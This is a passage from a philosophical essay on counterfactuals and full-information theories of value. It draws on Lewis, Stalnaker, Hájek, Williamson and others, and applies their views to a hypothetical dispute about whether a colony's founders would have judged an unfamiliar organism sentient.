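| Loyalty to the group | They favour whichever verdict will suit their own descendants | They judge as outsiders would |

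The neighbours hold the founders' temperament fixed and let the courts' rule change. They argue that the rule was the kind of mistake full information is meant to correct, whereas the founders' pity was the reason they made the agreement. The founders then conclude that the colony is sentient. The keepers hold the rule fixed and let the pity fade. They argue that the rule expressed what the founders meant by proof, and that long reflection is meant to restrain pity felt at first sight. The founders then do not judge the colony to be sentient. Both choices are reasonable, and both leave the founders recognisably themselves. Keeping both traits would not settle the matter, because the pity would favour judging the colony sentient and the rule would count against it.

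Holding the founders' loyalty fixed raises a different problem. Full information would include the fact that one community's descendants will keep a colony and the other's will object. Founders who learned this and stayed loyal might split into two sides. To prevent this, the communities would have to weaken the founders' loyalty or withhold a relevant fact from them, and the clause authorises neither.

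A follower of Lewis could object that we should not choose which traits to hold fixed one at a time. We should make one change, let the laws determine what follows, and accept whatever happens to the founders' pity and their courts. This fairly describes what Lewis's ordering requires once the change is specified. But "if they had been fully informed" does not specify whether the founders learn first about the colony's behaviour or its anatomy, and Lewis's ordering favours neither.

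### A coin wired to a Doomsday machine

Similarity doesn't settle which of two reasonable suppositions to use in the colony's case, and in other cases it does, but for a bad reason. Hájek imagines a coin whose landing is a matter of chance, wired to a Doomsday machine. If the coin lands heads, life goes on as usual, and if it lands tails, the machine destroys the world. Nobody ever tosses the coin, and the question is how it would have landed if someone had.

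Since the outcome is a matter of chance, it should not be true that the coin would have landed heads. But if closeness means resemblance, "it would have landed heads" is true on both Lewis's theory and Stalnaker's, because the heads-worlds, where life goes on, are far more like ours than the tails-worlds, which are in ruins. Hájek does not say how likely heads is, because the result is the same even if the coin is heavily biased towards tails.

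A reflection clause can have the same structure. Suppose both communities lived by harvesting sponge beds, and any argument that showed colony organisms to be sentient would have covered the sponges too. If the founders had concluded S, they would have had to give up their food and leave the coast, whereas if they had concluded the opposite, they would have gone on as before. Worlds where they conclude the opposite are therefore more like the actual world, which counts in the keepers' favour on a test of overall similarity, however good the arguments for S may be. More generally, such a test tends to favour whichever conclusion would have changed the parties' lives least. This is especially bad in a clause meant to protect unfamiliar creatures, because recognising a new claim to protection usually changes more than denying it.

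Lewis would probably answer as he did about Nixon. The heads-world contains traces of the toss, so it is only approximately similar to ours, and approximate similarity counts for little or nothing. Hájek replies that Lewis needs it to count for nothing, because if it counts even a little, the heads-world is slightly closer to ours, which is enough to make the counterfactual true. But if it counts for nothing, a world that carries on almost as ours does is no more similar to ours than a world blown to pieces, and it is hard to see why anyone would call this relation similarity.

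Lewis had a reason for writing "little or no importance" without choosing between "little" and "no". Rieger recounts Sidney Morgenbesser's example, in which a friend offers you good odds on an indeterministic coin. You decline, and the coin lands heads. It seems true that if you had bet on heads, you would have won. To get this result, we have to hold fixed how the coin landed, although that is a particular fact about what happened after you would have bet. Lewis took the example as a reason to give approximate similarity some small weight. Morgenbesser's coin therefore seems to require giving similarity some weight, while Hájek's requires giving it none. One could try to distinguish the two cases by causation, as Edgington does with the plane. Your bet would not have affected a toss that took place anyway, whereas nobody tossed the Doomsday coin, so there is no landing to hold fixed. This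 seems right, but it means that causal independence, rather than the amount of resemblance, determines what we hold fixed.

Hájek also claims to have a recipe for further counterexamples. Once the defender states a similarity ordering, Hájek links heads to whatever that ordering counts as more similar and tails to whatever it counts as less similar. The defender can avoid these counterexamples by counting only similarity before the toss. Hájek objects that nothing would then determine what billiard balls or jumping people would do even a moment later. That does not follow for deterministic processes, because the laws could still determine what happens next. The objection is correct for chancy processes, and the defender would have to accept it.

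Either escape would remove the founders' clause's bias towards conclusions that would have changed little. If similarity after the fork doesn't count, it no longer matters that S would have emptied the coast. But it also no longer matters whether the founders, as they reflect, remain anything like the people who signed. The laws of psychology might keep them similar for a few weeks of debate, but over an unlimited period they may become people of any kind.

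### When the actual subject drops out

A critic of theories that define value by idealised attitudes asks what an ant, a dog or a rock would value if it had full information. One could enlarge a dog's mind until it understood everything, or simply pick the all-knowing mind most similar to the dog's. Either way, it would be strange to let that mind decide whether to put the dog down. With the rock, it is hard to say what would make one all-knowing mind rather than another the one the rock would have become. The critic admits that this worry is hazy.

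It does suggest a test, which is to ask how the answer depends on the actual subject. What the informed Lonnie wants depends on Lonnie's upset stomach and his wish to feel better, so if he had been different, his good might have been too. Nothing in a rock determines what it would value if fully informed, so whoever answers that question has to supply the values. The founders are somewhere in between. As long as we keep their pity or their standard of proof, the verdict depends partly on them. If we let every trait change as far as full information might change it, two communities with different founders could end up consulting the same imagined judges, and there would be little reason to describe the result as what *these* parties would have concluded.

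### Is the indeterminacy wider than Lewis and Stalnaker thought?

Lewis and Stalnaker both expected context to settle most counterfactuals worth discussing. Rieger argues that the indeterminacy is deeper and more widespread. Some philosophers, such as Ian Phillips, deny that you would have won Morgenbesser's bet. Phillips holds that keeping the outcome fixed amounts to assuming that the toss was determined, which the story rules out. Rieger thinks that we sometimes keep fixed whatever the antecedent does not affect and sometimes rerun history from the point where it diverges, and that neither habit is a mistake. If so, there is no single default of the kind Lewis described.

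In another of Rieger's examples, a butler has committed a murder and the only other suspects are the gardener and the cook. Holmes saw the gardener at work at the time of the crime, so he can say afterwards that he suspected the cook because "if it hadn't been the butler, it would have been the cook". Watson saw the cook at work, so he can equally say that it would have been the gardener. Neither has any false information. Rieger suggests that such remarks have two readings, one that depends on the speaker's evidence and one about what would really have happened. Suppose the gardener had planned the murder with the butler and they had drawn straws to decide who would do it. On the second reading, it would then have been the gardener, whatever Holmes saw. Historians of the two communities who worked from different archives could likewise seem to disagree about the founders when their claims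 only reflected their different evidence.

Rieger contrasts this with the theory of knowledge, where philosophers disagree about the definition of knowledge but mostly agree about whether the person in a given story knows. With counterfactuals they disagree about the stories too. This disagreement is weaker evidence than he needs, because people can disagree about a question that has an answer, and because he picks hard cases. But common sense also supports him. He begins with an old joke about a boy on a first date who learns that the girl has no sister and asks whether, if she had one, the sister would like potato pancakes. Rieger thinks we laugh because we find it absurd that there could be a fact about this.

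He concludes that counterfactuals do not belong in a description of reality as it is apart from human interests, and that the best we can hope for is agreement among speakers. The communities are trying to settle a dispute, not to give such a description, so a shared understanding of what to keep fixed would be enough for them, but they lack one.

### Doing without similarity

Hájek, in *Similarity accounts of counterfactuals* (2025), rejects similarity accounts entirely. He argues that a typical counterfactual is a prediction made from an earlier moment on the supposition that things had gone differently. Nobody thinks a prediction about tomorrow is true because it describes the tomorrow most similar to some other day, so he sees no reason for similarity to matter when we predict from a supposition.

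Hájek gives an example in which you arrive a minute early for an appointment after a long journey, and asks whether you would have been on time if you had got lost. The smallest departure from what happened is a brief wrong turn that delays you by less than a minute, so similarity suggests that you would. But if the most likely mistake was to miss a turning and have to take a long detour, you would probably have been late. Hájek thinks that similarity and probability often give different answers in this way, and that probability is the better guide.

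Lewis's official ordering does no better here. Hájek did not click his fingers at any time last year. The later he had clicked them, the longer history would have matched ours exactly, so Lewis's ordering implies that if he had clicked them, he would have done so at midnight on New Year's Eve. It also implies that if everyone else who did not click their fingers had done so, they would all have clicked them together at midnight. A radioactive atom that did not decay last year gives a sharper result. The atom was less likely to decay in the last second of the year than in any other, yet the ordering implies that if it had decayed, it would have done so then.

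A clause about what the founders would have concluded if they had *at some time* been fully informed would have the same fault. Under the ordering, they would become fully informed as late as possible, so the arbiter would have to consult them in old age. If the founders grew harder as they aged, this could decide the colony's fate, although the drafters didn't have old age in mind.

Hájek traces part of the trouble with the phrase "most similar worlds" to "most" rather than "similar". A theory based only on the top-ranked worlds leaves out lower-ranked ones, even when they had a good chance of coming about. Suppose we are much more likely to visit Rome than Baghdad. Then in all the closest worlds where we are in a great ancient city on a river whose name begins with "Ti", we may be in Rome, on the Tiber. If so, the theory implies that if we were in such a city, we would be in Italy. Hájek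 and most of the people he asked judge this false, because Baghdad is on the Tigris. Many different situations would likewise fit the description "fully informed", and the founders' verdict in the nearest of them need not be their verdict in the rest.

He replaces similarity with conditional chance, the chance of the consequent given the antecedent. On his proposal,

A □→ C is true if and only if ch<sub>t</sub>(C | A) = 1,

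where ch<sub>t</sub> gives the chances at t, a time shortly before the antecedent would have come true. The time must not be *too* shortly before, or we would have to imagine Nixon lunging at the button. For the Doomsday coin, the chance of heads given a toss is less than one, so it is false that it would have landed heads, and what the machine does afterwards is irrelevant. The founders' sponge beds are irrelevant for the same reason, except so far as the prospect of losing them would have swayed the debate.

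This removes the bias, but an arbiter still has to choose the time from which to take the chances, and that choice fixes the founders' temperament, customs and knowledge. Hájek allows that the choice may be vague or depend on context, and suggests that we usually imagine a time when the antecedent was most likely to come true. For Nixon, that might be the height of the Cold War during his presidency. Hájek also holds that a counterfactual presupposes that its antecedent once had a chance above zero. The founders could have heard another witness or sat for another month, but they never had any chance of learning everything relevant about a creature that nobody would meet for two centuries.

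## Could anyone have full information?

Lewis's and Stalnaker's theories, unlike Hájek's, allow an antecedent that never had any chance of coming true, as long as it is true in some possible world, however remote. Critics of full-information theories doubt that anyone in any possible world has the information these theories require. If the critics are right, the clause may have an impossible antecedent.

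### Brandt's therapy and Railton's adviser

How much a person would have to know depends on the theory. Richard Brandt's *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979) requires fairly little. Brandt wanted to replace talk of what is good with talk of what people would rationally desire. He tested desires by a process he called cognitive psychotherapy, which Sennett, in *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires*, explains as repeatedly confronting a desire with relevant information, in an ideally vivid way and at an appropriate time. A desire is rational if it would survive this process or if the process would produce it. Brandt excluded the influence of anyone's prestige, evaluative language, rewards and punishments, and artificially induced feelings such as relaxation, because he wanted only facts and logic to change what the person wants.

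Velleman (1988) notes in *Brandt's Definition of Good* that Brandt requires the information to be available as well as relevant. Brandt counted information as available if it belonged to the accepted science of the person's day, or if public evidence and logic supported it. A founder who went through Brandt's therapy would therefore learn the anatomy known in her own time but no later discoveries.

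Brandt accepted that some desires might be so firmly learned in childhood that no information could weaken them, and his definition makes these desires rational. Sennett objects that a compulsive eater who knows the dangers would then have a rational desire to overeat. He suggests a third category for desires that are neither rational nor irrational because the treatment has no effect on them. The founders could face a similar problem. If their teachers had drilled the demand for an organ of feeling into them from infancy, it might survive any amount of information simply because they could no longer question it.

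In *Moral Realism*, Peter Railton (1986) requires much more. He imagines an actual person, A, becoming A+ by gaining full factual information about himself and his circumstances, and unlimited powers of thought and imagination. As with Lonnie, what counts is what A+ would want A to want, which may differ from what A+ wants for himself.

Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, illustrates why the difference matters with an uneducated labourer whose informed self has learned mathematics, enjoys proving theorems, and so would like a hard problem to work on. We can infer little from this about what would be good for the labourer, who has never had the training or the enjoyment. The informed self can allow for this if he instead considers the labourer's actual situation and decides what to want for him.

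But A+ then needs some standard for deciding what to want for A. Shemmer points out that if A+ wants leisure for himself and hard work for A, we should suspect him of a perverse wish to see A suffer. Railton can't require A+ to be benevolent, because benevolence means wanting to promote someone's well-being, and well-being is what the theory is supposed to define.

Shemmer also imagines an informed self who undergoes a religious conversion that his information permits but does not require, and who then wants his actual self to convert too. Another informed version of the same person could have the same information, reason just as well and never convert. So even if A+ is possible, there may be no single thing he would want. The founders' clause avoids the difficulty about benevolence, since it concerns what the founders would conclude, not what they would want for somebody else. But the convert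 example still applies to them, because full information might permit either verdict on the colony without requiring one.

### The same fact in a film and in a diagram

Velleman argues that people can represent one fact in many ways, and that different representations can affect desire differently. Brandt's requirement of ideal vividness does not determine which representation to use. Suppose the founders have to learn that the colony pulls away from a hot wire. They could watch a slow film of the colony recoiling, or study a diagram of the signal passing from one unfeeling part to the next. Both are accurate and can be vivid, but the film might strengthen the founders' pity while the diagram might weaken it.

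Even if fully informed people would have both, someone still has to decide how long they spend on each, which comes first, and whether the caption describes the colony as "flinching" or "withdrawing". Brandt's ban on evaluative language might exclude "flinching" as too sympathetic, though the neighbours would answer that "withdrawing" is too cold.

Velleman's objection shows that many different states of mind would fit the description of full information, not that full information is impossible. If some of these states lead to S and others to not-S, and none is closer than the others to how the founders actually were, the communities face a tie of the kind Lewis and Stalnaker disagreed about.

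### Remembering and comparing many lives

Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, goes further and argues that the approach is unworkable. On these theories, a person's informed self has to know what each life open to her would be like. Sobel doubts that a description can always convey this, since a person can learn some things only by experiencing them. He therefore considers two ways someone might learn what her possible lives are like by living them.

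In the serial version, the person gaining full information lives each of her possible lives in turn and remembers them all. But her memories of earlier lives change how she experiences later ones. One of Sobel's examples is the life of an Amish woman who does not know what other options society offers. Someone who remembers thirty years in a large city cannot find out what that life is like by living it, because not knowing about the alternatives is part of what it is like.

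In the amnesia version, she forgets each life before starting the next, and all her memories return at the end. This lets her live the Amish life without knowing about the others. But afterwards she has to compare the lives, and she remembers judging them by different standards. She found village life stifling when she lived in the city, and would have found city life empty when she lived in the village. Adopting the standards of either life would largely decide the comparison, but if she adopts neither, it is unclear what she would use to compare them. Sobel also worries that someone who had lived so many lives might see her actual, limited self much as we would see ourselves after a severe brain injury, and might even think that self better off dead.

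Murphy (1999) compares this criticism with a familiar complaint about John Rawls's imaginary contractors, who choose principles of justice without knowing who they are. The complaint is that they may be too abstract to choose anything. Murphy quotes Sobel's explanation that the limitations these theories remove "play a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value". The founders may have pitied injured creatures partly because they could be injured too, and it is hard to know how much of this pity would remain in people who had lived every kind of life.

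Rosati (1995), in *Full Information Accounts of the Good*, criticises the ideal of a "bird's-eye" standpoint that would take in the points of view of all the people we might become. Norlin (1995), who reviewed the paper, explains the difficulty with two choices. Someone choosing between liquorice and peach ice cream can try both without changing their tastes. Someone choosing between a sympathetic life, spent attending to other people, and a stubbornly obtuse one is deciding which sensibilities to develop. A normal person has to be a certain sort of person to appreciate either life fully. An adviser who could fully appreciate both would have to be so changeable that she had no personality of her own on which to base a preference.

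Rosati also doubts that such an adviser's wishes would have authority over the actual person. The adviser needs empathy to grasp how much someone's blunt remarks hurt her friends. If the person herself lacks empathy, she may not care what an empathetic adviser wants for her. Beaulieu (1997) replies in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments* that a person's motives include her ideals about what kind of person to be. A blunt person who wished she were kinder would then have some reason to listen to the adviser. The reply helps less with a person who is content to be obtuse.

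Loeb also raises practical difficulties. It would take many lifetimes to learn enough, and a person's judgement about what is good for her could keep changing as she learned more. A defender can answer that these are human limits, whereas the theory concerns an ideal. Loeb replies that removing the limits would mean breaking the laws of human psychology. He concludes that no single theory can accommodate both intuitions that make the approach attractive. One is that people's motives improve as they learn more, as when the thirsty man discovers the poison. The other is that a person's good must depend on her own motives. The first is a reason to keep adding information, but eventually the motives may no longer be recognisably hers.

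Loeb's arguments don't show that full information is impossible in the sense that matters for counterfactuals, because the laws of psychology could have been different and standard theories can handle antecedents that break laws of nature. Norlin seems right that Rosati doesn't demonstrate that her ideal adviser is impossible, only that trying to imagine one leads to vexing problems. The serial version does contain a contradiction if the person must remember the city while experiencing complete ignorance of it. The amnesia version avoids this contradiction because her ignorance and her memories come at different times. A second contradiction arises only if full information requires her to appreciate the obtuse life and the sympathetic life at the same moment, and appreciating one excludes appreciating the other. On a looser definition, she is possible but may have no settled preference. So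 whether the antecedent is impossible depends largely on how strictly the theory defines "full".

### If the antecedent is impossible, both communities are right

In *Counterpossibles in Semantics and Metaphysics*, Williamson gives two conditionals that seem to conflict. On the first, if whales were fish, they would behave differently from how they do now. On the second, if whales were fish, they would behave just as they do now. Whales are mammals by nature and presumably could not have been fish, so both sentences are counterpossibles, which are counterfactuals with impossible antecedents. On Lewis's and Stalnaker's theories, both are true, like the earlier pair about Hobbes and world hunger.

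Williamson shows that this result is not a quirk of either theory. It follows from assumptions that most semantic theories of this type share:

1. Whether A □→ C is true depends only on which possible worlds make A true, and on which of those also make C true.
2. If A is impossible, no possible world makes A true, so none makes both A and C true, whatever C is.
3. All counterfactuals with impossible antecedents must therefore have the same truth value.
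4. "If A had been so, A would have been so" is always true.
5. So they are all true.

Lewis had a separate argument about counterfactuals whose antecedents contradict themselves. He argued that a counterfactual ought to be true when its antecedent logically implies its consequent. In classical logic a contradiction implies everything, so all of these counterfactuals ought to be true.

If R is impossible, both communities' claims are true, and so is the claim that the founders would have judged the colony to be a teapot. An arbiter who protects a creature whenever R □→ S is true, and withdraws protection whenever R □→ not-S is true, has to do both. Railton's theory has the same problem. If the informed Lonnie is impossible, he would want the actual Lonnie to drink clear liquids, milk and poison, so on that theory all three would be good for the actual Lonnie.

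Williamson thinks we should accept the semantic result. He compares it with "Every unicorn is a fish", which most logicians count as true because there are no unicorns to be counterexamples. The sentence sounds wrong, but people who study logic learn to override that reaction. He also explains why true counterpossibles can be bad things to say. On his view, it is true that if Hobbes had squared the circle, he would have become Lord Chancellor, but saying so in a discussion of seventeenth-century politics would mislead the audience. The speaker should say instead that Hobbes could not have squared the circle. By the same reasoning, an arbiter who discovered that R was impossible should tell the communities so, and should not cite either of their claims as a reason for a ruling.

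Many philosophers would rather say that some of these counterfactuals are false. One of their examples, which Williamson bases on work by Daniel Nolan, concerns sick children in the mountains of South America in Hobbes's day. It seems plainly false that they would have cared if Hobbes had secretly squared the circle, since they could not have known about it and had more urgent worries. Williamson treats such reactions as inconclusive evidence against the standard view. He argues that we assess conditionals by a rule of thumb that usually works but goes wrong here.

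Some philosophers also have theoretical reasons to want some counterpossibles to be false. Williamson discusses those who believe that numbers could not exist but still want to use mathematics, by reasoning about what would be the case if numbers existed and the physical world were just as it is. This reasoning is worthless if every conclusion about the physical world follows equally well. A full-information theorist who admitted that A+ was impossible would need false counterpossibles for the same reason, since otherwise it would be true of every option that A+ would recommend it.

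Kai von Fintel proposed in 1998 that counterpossibles have a failed presupposition. If that failure leaves them without a truth value, neither community's claim is true or false. Williamson finds this too drastic. Someone explaining how we can tell that whales are not fish might sensibly say, "If whales were fish, they would behave quite differently", even to listeners who agree that whales could not have been fish.

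### Do impossible worlds bring the answer back?

Berit Brogaard and Joe Salerno (2013) keep the structure of Lewis's theory but add impossible worlds, which they treat as sets of sentences. These sets can be inconsistent and need not contain everything that follows from their sentences. As Williamson reports their rule, an impossible world is closer if it contains fewer sentences that formally conflict with the relevant background facts. If two worlds tie, the closer is the one that preserves more of the implications that the speaker would count as relevant and could recognise without further evidence.

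This gives sensible answers in easy cases. A world where Hobbes squares the circle and the sick children take no notice conflicts with fewer background facts than one where they rejoice. Even if Lonnie could not be fully informed, we can consider impossible worlds where he knows everything, has his usual stomach and wants to feel better. Worlds where he then recommends milk are further away because they violate an obvious implication. Impossible worlds can therefore keep Railton's theory from implying that someone should take poison.

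Impossible worlds don't give a definite answer about the colony. In one, the founders keep their pity and drop their demand for an organ of feeling. In another they do the reverse, and the verdicts differ as before. Each world conflicts with one background fact, and counting more finely doesn't break the tie. The first world might preserve "the founders pitied crabs" and "the founders pitied worms" as well as the general sentence about pity, but we could divide the demand for an organ into just as many sentences. Williamson finds it hard to believe that counting sentences could give a useful measure of closeness, especially when both worlds contain infinitely many.

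The communities would therefore be tied again. When the tied worlds are all possible, Lewis and Stalnaker agree that the founders would have either reached S or not reached it. But an impossible world can contain both "the founders concluded S" and "the founders did not conclude S", or neither. Unless some further rule excludes the worlds that contain neither, even this claim, R □→ (S or not-S), may be false.

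Williamson also objects that impossible worlds make the logic of counterfactuals oddly uneven. Brogaard and Salerno accept all the usual rules when the antecedent is possible. For example, Hesperus and Phosphorus are the same planet, so if a rocket would have hit Hesperus had it stayed on course, it would have hit Phosphorus. When the antecedent is impossible, they allow such substitutions to fail. Williamson asks how speakers could have come to use a conditional that behaves so differently in these rare cases. The two communities don't know whether R is possible, so they could not tell which rules of inference applied to their dispute until they had settled what human minds could contain.

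### Asking for less

A theorist can avoid these problems by requiring less information. Norlin observes that Rosati's arguments apply only to theories on which a person knows everything about her options. If "full information" meant everything the person was capable of knowing, Rosati might accept the account. Rosati describes "ordinary optimal conditions", in which someone is free of emotional distress and aware of the available information. People are sometimes in roughly those conditions, so the counterfactual's antecedent is possible.

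Brandt limits the information to the science of the person's own day, which also makes the antecedent possible. But Loeb objects that this makes a person's good depend implausibly on when they live. If Lonnie had fallen ill in a century when doctors recommended milk for every upset stomach, no information available to him would have counted against it. Milk might then have counted as good for him even though it made him worse.

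The founders' clause requires only *relevant* information, so somebody has to decide what is relevant. Brandt used a causal test, on which information is relevant if being aware of it would change what the person wants. On that test, the colony's smell might be relevant, because it could disgust the founders into indifference. If information is instead relevant only when it bears on whether the colony can suffer, the communities will disagree about what to include, because the neighbours think what matters is the colony's learning and the keepers think it is the colony's composition. The communities could leave the choice to the founders, but they would then have to ask what the founders would have counted as relevant if the founders had known more, which is another question of the same kind.

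Both communities would also agree that whether the colony is sentient is a relevant fact, if there is such a fact. Founders who knew it would reach the correct verdict whatever their temperament, so R □→ S would be true if and only if the colony was sentient. The clause would then have a determinate answer wherever sentience was determinate, but the communities could find that answer only by settling their original dispute.

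They could instead agree to give the founders only the facts that both sides already accept. People can know these facts, because the neighbours and the keepers already do. But the neighbours and the keepers disagree about what follows from them. The founders might have done better, since they had no colony to defend, but the antecedent's being possible is no reason to expect the same verdict in all the closest worlds.

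A defender of full-information theories could tolerate this in an account of well-being. If some informed versions of a person would recommend one life and others would recommend another, perhaps neither life is better for her. A theory of well-being does not have to rank every pair of lives, but an arbiter has to decide whether the keepers may go on as they are.

In *The Simple Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, Murphy proposes giving up idealised information and holds that a person's good consists in getting what she actually desires. Full-information theorists usually reject this view because people want harmful things by mistake. But the thirsty man in Loeb's example wants to quench his thirst, and he wants the poison in his glass only because he thinks it is water. Drinking it would not give him what he wants, and we can see this without asking what he would want if he knew more. This theory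 needs no informed adviser, and it also avoids Enoch's question about why anyone should idealise.

Krister Bykvist, in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, offers another way to do without a bird's-eye view. He argues that how good a life is for a person depends on how she feels about it while she is leading it, not on how she would have felt about it if she had never led it. On his view, her preference between two lives does not determine which is better for her, so Sobel's amnesiac would not need a neutral standpoint from which to prefer the village or the city.

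Both proposals rely on attitudes that people have, or would have in the course of an ordinary life. The founders had no attitude to the colony, because they had never heard of anything like it. If the communities drop full information from the clause, they still need a counterfactual, but it can be a more modest one, such as what the founders would have concluded if a traveller had described the colony at one of their meetings. Such a visit is possible, and it is a small enough change for Lewis's ordering to handle much as it handles Nixon's button. But the founders would have judged the traveller's report by the anatomy of their day, and the drafters asked for full information because they did not want their descendants to be bound by that anatomy.

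## If reflection has chancy steps, are all claims about its outcome false?

Even if the communities ask only what the founders would have concluded from a traveller's report, every possible answer may be false. Hájek, in *Counterfactual scepticism and antecedent-contextualism*, claims that most counterfactuals people have ever spoken or thought are false. This thesis, counterfactual scepticism, applies to "If you had dropped the plate, it would have broken" as much as to claims about imaginary debates.

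The first premise is that chance undermines "would". In Boylan's formulation, from *Counterfactual Skepticism is (Just) Skepticism*, A □→ C is false if there would have been any chance of not-C had A been so. An untossed coin shows why someone might believe this. Hájek argues that if some further fact made it true that the coin would have landed heads, the toss would not have been a matter of chance. The argument works just as well if the chance of tails is one in a million.

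If quantum mechanics is right, very few events are certain to go as we expect. A dropped plate has a minute chance of passing through the floor, so on Hájek's view it is false that a plate would have broken if we had dropped it. The same reasoning applies to the founders' easiest cases. Suppose the traveller had brought an ordinary dog to the meeting. The founders would almost certainly have judged it sentient, but if there was one chance in a billion that they would not, then on Hájek's view it is false that they would have.

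### Why a high chance is not enough

Most people will answer that one chance in a billion is too small to matter. This amounts to a rule that if C would have had a high enough chance of happening, C would have happened. Hájek objects by applying the rule repeatedly. Take a coin with a 0.999999 chance of heads, and suppose someone had tossed it 100 million times. The rule implies that the first toss would have landed heads, that the second would have too, and so on for every toss.

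Hájek then combines these claims by Agglomeration, his name for the inference Pollock and Herzberger relied on: if A □→ B and A □→ C are both true, so is A □→ (B and C). It follows that the coin would have landed heads 100 million times in a row. But the expected number of tails in a series of that length is 100, and the chance of none is 0.999999<sup>100,000,000</sup>, or about 3.7 × 10<sup>−44</sup>. The chance of at least one tail is therefore so close to 1 that the same rule makes it true that the coin would have landed tails at least once, which contradicts the first result.

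Either the rule or Agglomeration must be rejected. Lewis and Stalnaker both accept Agglomeration for any finite number of claims, and it is hard to see how it could fail here. Under the rule, each claim about a toss is *true*, and joining truths together does not produce a falsehood, even though small doubts about each toss can add up to doubt about the whole series.

Li, in *A Direct Argument from Counterfactual Skepticism to Future Skepticism*, gets the same contradiction from smaller numbers, with a threshold of 0.9 and 1,000 tosses of a coin that has a 0.99 chance of heads. An agreement could produce it too. Suppose the communities list 2,302 open questions of interpretation, and that the founders would have sent each question to a separate panel whose verdict had no effect on the others. Each panel would have had a 0.999 chance of reaching the verdict that everyone expects. An arbiter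 decides to count a "would" as true whenever the chance is above 0.9. She can then reason as follows:

1. Each panel would have had a 0.999 chance of reaching the expected verdict, so each panel would have reached it.
2. By Agglomeration, all 2,302 panels would have reached the expected verdicts.
3. The chance of this is 0.999<sup>2,302</sup>, which is about 0.09994.
4. The chance of at least one unexpected verdict is therefore about 0.90006, which is above 0.9, so at least one panel would have reached an unexpected verdict.

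The second and fourth steps contradict each other. With 2,301 questions, the chance in the fourth step falls to 0.89996 and the formal contradiction disappears, but the arbiter is still committed to saying that every verdict would have been as expected, even though the chance of that is about one in ten. If the threshold is raised to 0.99, the contradiction returns once there are 4,603 questions.

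The calculation assumes that the verdicts are independent, which may be unrealistic, since a single principle about pain could settle hundreds of the questions. If the verdicts were perfectly correlated, the chance that all of them were as expected would still be 0.999. Hájek's lottery argument does not assume independence. Suppose eleven founders would have drawn lots to decide who spoke first. Each would have had a ten in eleven chance, about 0.909, of not speaking first, so the arbiter's rule implies that each would not have spoken first. Agglomeration then implies that nobody would have spoken first, although the draw would certainly have picked someone. For any threshold t below 1, a fair lottery with more than 1/(1 − t) tickets has the same result.

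Hájek argues that "would" is unsafe even when the draw is unfair and one outcome is far likelier than the alternative, because we can divide a likely outcome into many unlikely ones. Suppose the founders had a 0.95 chance of reaching S, and could have reached it through any one of a hundred arguments, each with a chance of 0.0095. Not-S, with a chance of 0.05, is then likelier than any single route to S. If not-S is so improbable that it would not have happened, the same is true of each of the hundred routes, and it follows that the founders would not have reached S.

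Some probability theorists have defended a similar rule about the actual future, Cournot's Principle, according to which improbable events will not happen. Someone who told every ticket-holder in a large lottery that she would lose would be wrong only about the winner. The counterfactual rule has no such record of correct predictions, because nobody can check the results of a lottery that never took place.

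These arguments show that a high chance does not by itself make a counterfactual true, but not that each of the arbiter's 2,302 claims is false. On Hawthorne's view, most of them might be true and a few false, without anyone being able to tell which. To rule this out, Hájek has to return to his first premise and insist that no fact about the panels would single out the exceptions. Boylan, who rejects scepticism, grants that it looks unmotivated to accept some claims of this kind and deny others.

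### "Might not" and "would"

Hájek also reaches his conclusion from claims about what *might* have happened. Write A ◇→ C for "if A had been so, C might have been so". Lewis's definition of "might" makes it the dual of "would", as "some" is of "every":

A □→ C is true if and only if A ◇→ not-C is false.

"Every door on the street is red" is true exactly when "Some door on the street is not red" is false. "Would" and "might" are related in the same way. If the untossed coin had been tossed, it might have landed tails, because there would have been a chance of tails. So it is false that it would have landed heads.

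Defenders of Conditional Excluded Middle reject Lewis's definition, but Hájek needs only the weaker claim that "it would land heads" and "it might land tails" cannot both be true. He asks readers to try saying aloud that a coin might land tails if tossed, and that it would land heads if tossed. He also considers someone who says that the coin might not land heads and then adds, "Furthermore, it's not true that it would." The "furthermore" is puzzling because the second remark seems to add nothing to the first. If you tell me that the coin would have landed heads, I can disagree simply by pointing out that it might not have. Hájek attributes the conflict to the fact that "it would land heads" rules out every possibility of tails, whereas "it might land tails" requires at least one.

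A sentence can sound wrong without being contradictory. "It's raining and I don't believe it's raining" sounds odd but could be true, and Stalnaker and Keith DeRose explain the clash between "might not" and "would" along similar lines. Boylan thinks that anyone who offers such an explanation usually has to give independent evidence for it. We don't look for such an explanation when someone says, "I know it's raining but it isn't raining", because we have no other reason to think that people can know falsehoods. This places the burden of proof fairly, but anyone who finds the evidence can still challenge Hájek's premise.

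If the premise is right, the keepers could concede that the founders would very probably have judged the colony sentient. They could still refute R □→ S by showing that the founders might not have.

### Why false, and not indeterminate?

Stalnaker's theory, with supervaluation, makes it indeterminate whether the untossed coin would have landed heads. Hájek thinks it is false that it would have. Tails definitely had a chance, so it is true that the coin might have landed tails. He argues that this makes "it would have landed heads" false, just as a car's being blue all over makes it false, and not merely unsettled, that the car is green all over. Duality gives a shorter argument. If "it would have landed heads" were indeterminate, its denial, "it might not have landed heads", would be indeterminate too, but that denial is true.

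Hájek adds that calling these counterfactuals indeterminate rather than false would still conflict with common sense, because people who say that a jumper would have come down believe that what they say is true.

If both claims about the colony are false, whether the colony is protected depends on how the drafters worded the clause. If Hájek is right, and there was always some chance of a different judgement, the wording also decides whether anything else is protected, however clear the founders' opinions were. A clause that protects only what the founders would have judged sentient would then protect nothing, not even dogs. If the clause instead protects everything except what they would have judged not to be sentient, it would protect even clockwork toys.

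### Chance in the founders' debate

Chance could enter the founders' reflection at several points. They might draw lots for the first speech, and the first speaker might frame the question in a way that keeps influencing the others. A useful comparison might occur to one delegate on her walk home, or to nobody. We don't know how often random events in single nerve cells change what a person thinks next, but Hájek's argument requires only some chance of a different verdict, and quantum mechanics seems to provide one for brains as it does for plates.

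These chances differ enormously. The chance that a freak event in every founder's brain would have led them to deny that a dog can feel is too small for any arbiter to worry about. But if the verdict on the colony depended on who drew the first speech, the chance of S might be close to one half. Hájek counts the claims about the dog and the colony as equally false, since he does not believe in degrees of truth. An arbiter would want to know how high the chances are, because that is what distinguishes the two cases.

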